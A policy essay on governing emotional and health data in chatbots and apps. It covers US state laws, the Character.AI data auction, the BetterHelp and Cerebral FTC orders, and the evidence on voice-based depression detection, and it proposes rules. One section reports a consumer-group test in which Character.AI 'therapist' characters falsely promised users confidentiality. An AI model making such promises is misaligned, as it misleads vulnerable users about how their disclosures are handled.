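- Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1542, which would have banned businesses from selling or sharing sensitive personal information with third parties. Even this might have missed many chats, because California doesn't count a message as sensitive when the business is its intended recipient.
- SB 923 extends the right to delete from data that a business collected from a person to data that it collected about them. This could help Ruth remove labels she never supplied, if courts accept that a company "collects" an inference it made itself.
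- SB 690 limits one kind of private lawsuit over website tracking but leaves wiretapping claims alone, so users can still bring those over trackers that copy their conversations.

From January 2027, browsers in California must also let users send every website a single signal not to sell or share their data, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. That could reduce the leaks to outside trackers, but it would not affect a chatbot company that selects the advertisements itself.

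Enforcement will be uneven. JCOTS warns that attorneys general often lack the staff for this work, and that terms such as "reasonable efforts" may stay vague without a technical agency to interpret them. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that Washington and Oregon let individuals sue, with fixed damages in Oregon. Companies may also challenge the laws under the First Amendment, arguing that a chatbot's output is protected speech or that users have a right to receive it.

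### California's ban on reading emotions at work

California has a rule on emotion inference, but it applies only to employers. *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom signed AB 1883 on 30 September 2026. The law bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer or predict workers' emotional states or to collect data from their nervous systems. California laws generally take effect on 1 January of the following year unless they specify another date.

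California's ban may be broader than the EU's. Santiago (2026), in *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work*, writes that the bill's surveillance tools can include any system that collects employees' data, communications, biometrics or behaviour by means other than direct observation. On that reading, software that infers anger from staff emails would be illegal in California but fall outside the EU's ban. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes the law more narrowly, as a ban on predicting emotions from biometric data. The broad reading seems more likely because Santiago's account follows the bill's definitions more closely.

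The penalties are modest, at up to $500 per violation, although courts can add punitive damages and legal fees. Some defence, space and aircraft work under federal rules or contracts is exempt. Legislators also narrowed the proposal. An earlier version would have banned inferences from the way workers walk. The California Assembly committee that analysed that version called the targeted practices "particularly invasive and scientifically questionable".

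### Senator Markey's question

Congress has not yet passed a chatbot law, but the House has approved the KIDS Act, which would ban using minors' data for targeted advertising. A July 2026 draft bill (U.S. Congress, 2026) would forbid chatbot companies from telling users that their chats are confidential and would require the government to get a warrant before obtaining those chats.

On 22 January 2026, less than a week after OpenAI announced its advertising plans, Senator Edward Markey (2026) sent letters questioning OpenAI, Anthropic and other chatbot companies about emotional advertising. He warned that they could suggest products when users were emotionally vulnerable and disguise advertising as a friend's recommendation. The FTC once published a similar warning about exploiting emotional dependence but has since deleted it.

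Markey acknowledged OpenAI's safeguards but asked whether a conversation about a crisis, even one without advertisements, could still determine which advertisements the person saw later. He considered such spillover "not only possible but predictable". He also asked whether the company would use data from outside ChatGPT, and whether commercial agreements would influence how it trained its models.

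The senator wanted answers by 12 February. Anthropic publicly answered the main question that month by ruling out advertising in Claude. It isn't clear whether or how OpenAI replied, but its placement policy and help page still don't rule out the spillover. A senator's letter can't compel a company to reply or change its practices, but it makes silence on a specific point more noticeable.

### Selling Character.AI's conversations

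Character.AI announced bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, after facing lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. The data it put up for auction included chat histories and risk scores.

Congress addressed part of this problem in a 2005 law, passed after the failed online toy shop Toysmart tried to sell its customer list. If a company's privacy policy promised not to pass on personal information, the company can sell that information in bankruptcy only if the sale complies with the policy or a judge approves it after the appointment of an independent privacy ombudsman. But many policies reserve the right to transfer data when the business changes hands. The law was also written for customer lists, and it defines personal information mainly as names, contact details and similar data that customers provide. That definition does not clearly cover a conversation about self-harm, and it is even less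 likely to cover a risk score that the company calculated itself.

Attorneys general from 42 jurisdictions objected that the buyer could ignore the existing privacy policy and resell the chats. A bidder won the auction in early December with an offer of more than $32 million. Even if the buyer paid only for the data, the price would be roughly $1.50 for each of the 21 million US accounts.

Character.AI's promise not to transfer the data of users under 18 is a real concession, but it depends on the company knowing who is under 18. If a teenager passed as an adult, their data would be sold along with the adults' data. The company's announcement mentions no binding limit on resale.

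The judge could ask for more when considering the sale on 7 and 8 December. In 2025 many states objected when the genetic testing company 23andMe sold its customers' data in bankruptcy. The court approved the sale after the buyer, a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder, promised to honour the existing privacy policies and let customers delete their data. Similar conditions would let Character.AI's users delete their conversations, but only if they noticed that the company had been sold.

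### Four proposals for consumer products

A ban on emotion inference would extend the workplace rules that the EU and California already have to homes. It would protect Ruth fairly well when she speaks to her assistant, since the assistant can cancel a table reservation without estimating her mood. The main objection is that it would also stop a chatbot from responding to grief in a typed message. Legislators could avoid this by limiting the ban to biometric data, as the EU does, but then it wouldn't cover typed messages, from which software can learn the most.

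A ban on advertising uses would still let companies infer emotions but forbid them to select advertisements based on what people confide. The practical objection is that companies would lose revenue that funds free access. This objection is weaker against a rule that covers only emotional conversations, but such a rule would depend on software to identify them. A rule against using any conversation for advertising would be simpler to enforce but would cost companies more.

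American legislators would also have to consider *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law against using doctors' prescription records for marketing. The court objected partly because Vermont let others use the same records for other purposes. A chatbot rule that restricted advertisers alone could face the same challenge.

Separate consent would mean asking Ruth specifically whether the company may infer her mood or use it for advertising. This would let people who want a mood tracker choose one, which a general ban would prevent. The main objection is that few people know what they would be agreeing to, and most will click whatever closes the consent box. Ruth also can't consent for her sister, though the chat includes their quarrels. At a minimum, refusing would have to carry no penalty, unlike opting out of ChatGPT's advertisements.

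A duty of loyalty would forbid companies from using what people confide in them against those people's interests. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued that some online companies should owe their users duties like those doctors and lawyers owe their clients, who also reveal secrets because they depend on them. Such a duty would cover a subscription service that exploits loneliness to keep customers, which an advertising ban would not, and it wouldn't require anyone to define emotion recognition.

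Lina Khan and David Pozen made the main objection to a duty of loyalty to users in 2019. A company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, who profit from the advertising, so a duty to users could conflict with those duties or mean very little. "Loyalty" is also vague, and a company might wait years to learn whether a judge considers it disloyal to offer a lonely customer a discount at midnight. Legislators could respond by listing specific disloyal acts, such as timing an offer to a user's distress or selling a user's confidences to a buyer who won't accept the same duty. The list would be easier to enforce than the general principle, but companies would soon look for ways to profit from loneliness that it didn't cover.

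## How emotional data should be governed in health applications

Therapists already owe their patients something like the duty of loyalty that Balkin wants for online companies. If Ruth tells a therapist at a US clinic that she keeps laying two places at dinner, the clinic generally can't use this for another company's marketing without her written consent. If she types the same sentence into a wellness app or a general chatbot, the law that binds the clinic usually doesn't apply.

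### Where HIPAA stops

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) protects health information according to who holds it. It applies to health insurers, firms that process medical claims, and most doctors, therapists and hospitals, along with contractors that handle patient data for them. According to FTC guidance, it does not cover many makers of fitness trackers and diet apps. Health information can also lose HIPAA protection when it is copied to another holder. If a patient downloads her clinic records and uploads them to a chatbot, HIPAA still covers the clinic's copy but usually not the chatbot's.

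Gross and van Kolfschooten, in *Advertising to the distressed*, argue that chatbots have become almost therapeutic without taking on a therapist's duty of confidentiality. They worry that a company could classify an anxious user as a "stress reactor" and show them ads for expensive therapy apps. They give no evidence that any chatbot company does this, and the privacy policies they quote only partly support this worry. Character.AI's policy allows tailored advertising, but the passage they quote from ChatGPT's policy lists service providers such as hosting and payment firms, not advertisers. Still, HIPAA wouldn't stop a chatbot company from classifying users this way.

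### Three laws that fill part of the gap

The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule requires many companies outside HIPAA to report breaches of health data. Amendments from July 2024 clarify that it covers health app developers. The FTC counts unauthorized sharing as a breach, so an app that sends users' medical details to an advertising network without their consent must notify those users within 60 days. It must also notify the FTC and, if the breach affects at least 500 people in one state, the local media. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $53,088.

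The rule applies only to electronic health records that can draw information from several sources. It probably doesn't cover a mood diary that holds only what Ruth types. If the diary can also sync with a fitness watch, the rule probably applies, even if she never connects one. In either case, the rule doesn't restrict what the diary's maker itself does with her entries.

The *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) goes further because it also governs collection. A company may collect health data only with consent for a specified purpose, or to the extent needed to provide what the person asked for. Sharing the data for any other reason requires separate consent. Selling it requires a signed authorization that names the buyer and expires after a year, and the company can't refuse service to someone who won't sign.

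Under this law, collecting data includes inferring it, and health data includes anything about a person's health that an algorithm derives from other information. If a company works out from Ruth's recipes and late hours that she is probably depressed, it has collected health data. The label "sadness" might not qualify by itself, because the data has to identify her health status. But the law also protects data showing that someone is seeking a health service, which it defines as any service to assess, measure, improve or learn about a person's health. A court could decide that asking a chatbot how to cope with grief counts as seeking such a service.

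Both the state and private individuals can enforce the law, according to the Washington Attorney General's Office. But the first private lawsuit, against an online retailer, came only in February 2025, LexBlog reports, so courts have had little time to interpret it. Washington also has no general consumer privacy law, as WilmerHale's *Washington Attorney General Publishes First Data Privacy Report* (2026) notes. Emotional data that doesn't count as health data therefore gets much less protection there.

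Utah's law is the strictest on advertising. Under the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), the supplier of a mental health chatbot may not sell or share what users type, or their identifiable health information, with a few exceptions. It also may not use their messages to choose which product to advertise to them or how to present the advertisement. The advertising ban isn't limited to advertisements inside the chat, so it seems to rule out the spillover that Senator Markey asked about. Fines reach $2,500 per violation.

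Utah's law covers a chatbot only if it holds conversations like those with a therapist and either claims to help with mental health or would lead a reasonable person to believe it can. It's unclear whether a general chatbot meets this test. JCOTS sees little sense in separating companion chatbots from general ones that people use for company, because the risks come from the same technology and design. The same objection applies to Utah's definition.

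| Where Ruth mentions the two places at dinner | Main US health privacy rule | Can the service use it to choose an advertisement? |
|---|---|---|
| To her therapist at a clinic | HIPAA | Generally only with her written permission |
| In a mood diary that can sync with a watch | FTC breach rule | Yes, unless it promised not to; giving the entry to advertisers without permission would be a breach |
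| In the same diary, in Washington | My Health My Data Act | Only with her consent, if the entry counts as health data |
| To a therapy chatbot in Utah | Utah's 2025 law | No, except to advertise the chatbot itself |
| To a general chatbot in a state with no such law | None | Yes, unless it promised not to |

### BetterHelp and Cerebral

BetterHelp is an online counselling service that matches people with licensed human therapists, so its customers had good reason to expect confidentiality. According to the FTC, its sign-up questionnaire asked whether they had experienced depression or suicidal thoughts and whether they took medication. BetterHelp assured them that the information would "stay private between you and your counselor". It also displayed a HIPAA seal, although no agency or outside body had checked its practices (FTC, *BetterHelp, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid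 Public Comment*, 2023).

The FTC alleged that BetterHelp used this information for advertising and passed it to four companies. SC Media gives the details:

| Recipient | What BetterHelp allegedly disclosed |
|---|---|
| Facebook | Nearly 2 million email addresses, covering all current and former clients in 2017; in another campaign, the fact that 1.5 million users had been in therapy before |
| Snapchat | IP and email addresses of about 5.6 million former visitors |
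| Criteo | Email addresses of 70,000 users, including people who had considered Pride or faith-based counselling |
| Pinterest | Visitors' email addresses over a one-year period |

When Facebook receives a list of therapy clients' email addresses, it learns that their owners have sought therapy, even though an address alone reveals nothing about depression. BetterHelp shared the data of over 7 million people, according to the FTC attorney Lesley Fair. According to the complaint reproduced in Clym's *FTC Settles Charges For Use Of Sensitive Data For Advertising*, the company let a junior analyst decide which health data to upload. Fortune (2023) reported that BetterHelp called the sharing "industry-standard practice". The company settled without admitting the allegations.

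BetterHelp paid $7.8 million for partial refunds, about four days of its 2021 revenue. The other remedies are a more useful model. The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars BetterHelp from giving third parties health information for advertising, including anything software derives from it. BetterHelp must get express consent for other disclosures and tell past recipients to delete what they received without consent. It must also publish a schedule for deleting data and have an independent assessor check its privacy practices every two years for 20 years.

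The advertising ban covers only disclosure to third parties. A chatbot company that chooses advertisements itself could follow such an order and still base that choice on what people confide.

The order against Cerebral, whose crisis detector had cut waits to minutes, closes this gap by restricting the company's own use of health information for advertising. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, called this remedy "first-of-its-kind," according to HealthExec's *Mental health platform fined $7M by FTC for sharing data with advertisers*. The FTC said tracking tools on Cerebral's website and apps had sent out names, birth dates, medical and prescription histories, and insurance details. The information reached at least 20 third parties, directly or indirectly, MediaPost reports. Cerebral used it to advertise to existing users again and to find new customers who resembled them.

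Cerebral's security was also poor, and the way patients logged in exposed some of their medical information to other patients, according to Healthcare Dive. About $5.1 million of Cerebral's payment went to refunds for customers misled by its cancellation policy, and the rest was a penalty. According to the complaint, the former chief executive, Kyle Robertson, was to blame for the decision to exploit patient data. Robertson had not agreed to a settlement when The Markup (2024) reported on the case.

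HIPAA's limits don't fully explain what went wrong, because Cerebral reported the disclosures to the federal health department in 2023 as a HIPAA breach. Extending HIPAA to every chatbot would therefore help only if someone also checked what data the companies' software was sending out.

### When the chatbot makes the promise

Two consumer groups, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, tested five popular "therapist" and "psychiatrist" characters on Character.AI. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026) describes how a tester discussed mental health with each character and asked whether it would share what the tester said. All five promised confidentiality. One answered, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me. That's a promise." The psychiatrist character made an exception for a risk of harm, as a real psychiatrist might.

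Character.AI's terms gave the company the right to distribute and commercialize what users submitted, and users apparently couldn't opt out of having their chats used for training. An on-screen notice said everything in the conversation was fiction. Hengesbach and Winters consider this confusing at best, and they are right, because a user could easily think the notice applied to the character's life story but not to what it promised. Their study covers only five characters on one platform and doesn't show what the company did with the chats.

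Hengesbach and Winters want a law against chatbots that misrepresent their privacy protections. The FTC could also try using its existing power over deceptive practices, as it did against BetterHelp. But BetterHelp's staff wrote its privacy promises, whereas a language model generated the ones on Character.AI. Character.AI could reply that the company never made those promises and that its terms contradicted them. Operators can avoid this dispute by having the software answer any question about confidentiality with a fixed, accurate text.

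### Health features inside general chatbots

Companies that make general chatbots now also invite users to share their medical records. In January 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a separate area of ChatGPT where users can connect records and apps such as Apple Health. OpenAI said at the launch that it would not train its foundation models on these conversations, and that ChatGPT Health could use information from a user's ordinary chats but not the other way around. Anthropic announced similar connections for Claude the same month and promised not to train on the connected health data.

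The one-way barrier is good design, but it protects only what users put behind it. Ruth wrote about her dinner table in an ordinary chat, and she probably didn't think of it as a health question. Consumer features like these fall outside HIPAA, although OpenAI sells hospitals a separate product that supports HIPAA compliance. The FTC's breach rule probably covers ChatGPT Health, because the product can combine records from several sources. Any other protection depends on promises the companies can revise, as OpenAI has already done with its rules on health advertisements.

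### What a voice could reveal about illness

The best reason to let a health service analyse a patient's voice is that it might detect an illness the patient hasn't mentioned. Alexa Mazur and colleagues tested a voice model for detecting depression in *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* (2025). Adults in the United States and Canada spoke for at least 25 seconds and filled in a standard depression questionnaire. Among 4,456 people whose recordings weren't used to train the model, it flagged 71.3% of those whose answers indicated moderate to severe depression and cleared 73.5% of the others. Some of the researchers worked for Kintsugi, the company that made the tool.

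If 100 of 1,000 people were depressed, the model would flag about 71 of them and about 239 of the 900 who were not, so only 23% of the people flagged would be depressed. That is good enough for a clinic to offer everyone flagged a proper assessment, but much too weak to justify writing "depressed" in anyone's record. Also, the model predicts a questionnaire score rather than a clinician's diagnosis. The questionnaire covers low mood, poor sleep and loss of appetite, so someone whose spouse died three weeks ago could score high without having a depressive illness.

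The model was tested on people it had not been trained on, but they came from the same study as the people in its training data. Other research gives reason to expect worse results in another country or an ordinary clinic. Visar Berisha and colleagues (2022) compared published studies that used speech to detect Alzheimer's disease and other cognitive impairment, and found that studies with larger samples reported lower accuracy. More data should normally improve a model, so the small studies had probably overstated their results.

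Sergio Burdisso and colleagues (2024) found a different problem in transcripts from a popular collection of interviews about depression. Models given the interviewer's side learned to look for questions about past mental health problems, and the researchers reached an F1 score of 0.90 by deliberately exploiting this shortcut. A model that relies on it would be of little use in a kitchen assistant, which doesn't conduct interviews.

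Schiaffino Morales and colleagues describe the evidence on emotion recognition in healthcare as limited by inconsistent methods and reporting, and they didn't formally rate the 170 studies they reviewed for risk of bias. Detecting illness from speech is promising enough to justify research, but not yet enough to justify letting a wellness app tell its users, or anyone else, that those users are ill.

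### Six rules for health uses

The laws and orders already contain most of what a good set of rules would need:

1. A service may infer an emotional or health state only for a purpose it has named, and only as far as that purpose requires. Washington's law supplies most of this, and Roemmich and Andalibi's inference minimization adds the limit. The purpose has to be as specific as "deciding whether to offer a crisis line".
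2. Neither a message nor a label derived from it may influence which advertisement the person sees, when they see it or how it is worded. Utah's ban should cover any chatbot that discusses a user's health, whatever its maker calls it.
3. Labels expire after a short, published period unless the user or a clinician has a reason to keep them.
4. Any inference that the requested service doesn't need requires its own consent, and refusing must cost the user nothing.
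5. An independent auditor checks how the software behaves as well as the company's paperwork. JCOTS finds that commercial chatbots currently lack independent, verifiable safety testing.
6. Researchers can get access to data under the supervision of an ethics board, but what they learn about a participant never returns to that person's commercial profile.

Together, these rules would still let a chatbot respond to grief in a message. Three cases show where they need exceptions.

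### A crisis alert

On Thursday Ruth writes to the chatbot that she sees no point in the weekend, and on Saturday she asks about the dose of her husband's sleeping tablets. The chatbot may connect the two messages because safety is a named purpose and a safe answer is part of what she asked for. If labels expired after a day, Thursday's label would be gone by then. A 30-day limit would preserve it and leave much less data to steal or sell than a permanent record. If a specialist decides that an alarm was false, as about a third of Cerebral's were, the company should delete the label immediately.

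Contacting Ruth's sister is a more serious step. Ideally, Ruth would choose a contact in advance, when she is calm, and a trained person would check the alarm before anyone sends an alert. Utah's law, read literally, might forbid even this. Its exceptions allow a mental health chatbot to share health information with healthcare providers, health plans and certain contractors, but not with a relative the user has chosen.

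HIPAA is more sensible here, since it lets a clinic disclose information to prevent a serious and imminent threat. Chatbots need a similar exception with strict limits. The sister needs to know that Ruth may be in danger, but she doesn't need the transcript, which includes what Ruth wrote about her.

### A clinical study

Suppose a university wants to test whether a voice model can detect depression in bereaved people over 60. If the true detection rate is about 71%, the number of depressed participants needed to measure it to within five percentage points is

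n = 1.96² × 0.71 × 0.29 / 0.05² ≈ 316

If one volunteer in ten is depressed, the researchers need about 3,160 volunteers. They also have to keep the recordings until clinicians have assessed everyone, which a 30-day limit would make impossible.

Research therefore needs its own time limit. Washington's law exempts some public-interest research if an independent board has approved it and checked its safeguards, including those against re-identification. Volunteers should also consent to the study separately from any app they use. The recordings should stay in a secure facility, because people can be identified by their voices even when no name is attached.

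Companies may be tempted to label ordinary product development as research. The BetterHelp order leaves some room for this because its definition of a third party excludes outside firms that use customer data only for "internal research" to develop BetterHelp's products. The order requires such use to be necessary and proportionate, but an ethics board would be a better judge of what counts as research than the company that profits from it.

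### A wellness app changes hands

Suppose Ruth records her mood in a grief app every day for a year, and then an advertising company buys the app. Under the Washington State Legislature's definitions, transferring her data as part of a merger or bankruptcy is neither a sale nor sharing, so nobody has to ask her first. The buyer must meet the law's obligations and would need her consent to use the data for a purpose the app had not disclosed, but it could ask for that consent the day after the purchase.

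Utah's law has no exception for mergers. On its face, it bars the supplier of a mental health chatbot from selling users' data as a separate asset, even in a bankruptcy. The law is less clear about a sale of the whole company, since the data then stays with the same supplier. BetterHelp's order avoids this problem by binding the company's "successors and assigns".

The six rules should also bind any buyer. Before the transfer, the app should notify users, give them time to delete their data, and delete the data of anyone who doesn't respond. Otherwise people who stopped using the app years ago would lose their protection because they no longer read its emails. Even if every other protection fails, a 30-day retention limit would mean the buyer receives at most 30 of Ruth's daily mood scores instead of 365.

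### Whether strict rules slow useful care

Developers can object that each of these rules has drawbacks. Audits are expensive for a small company, and someone in distress may give up when a consent form appears. Short retention periods can mean deleting information that a clinician would want. Where therapists are scarce, a delay could leave people with no help.

The objection is weak against the advertising rule, because a chatbot can notice that Ruth is in danger without selling anything. BetterHelp's figures cast some doubt on one reply a company could make, that advertising brings in the patients and the money. The conduct described in the complaint ended in December 2020, according to a statement by Christine Wilson, then an FTC commissioner, in the FTC's published analysis. BetterHelp's revenue still rose from over $345 million in 2020 to over $720 million in 2021, according to the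 complaint text that Clym reproduces. Demand for online therapy was high during the pandemic, so the figures don't show that the sharing had no commercial value, but the company could grow without it.

Utah shows how a state can reduce the burden on developers. Before passing its law, it made an agreement with the makers of a mental health chatbot for students, under a programme that relaxes some rules while the state watches the results. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*, that experience helped shape the law. Suppliers accused of breaking the law also have a defence if they write a detailed safety policy, follow it and file it with the state, Mondaq reports. This gives small developers some certainty, but a filed policy does not replace an audit.

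A service doesn't have to ask for consent during a crisis. It can ask about optional inferences at sign-up, with each one switched off by default, and it needs no separate consent to reply to a message about sleeping tablets.

The objection is strongest against short retention periods. A relapse into depression can take months to develop, and a clinician who wants to know whether a patient's speech has slowed needs earlier recordings for comparison. If Ruth's doctor offered this kind of monitoring and she agreed, the clinic should be able to keep the measurements for the length of her treatment. The company that supplies the software shouldn't keep its own copy.
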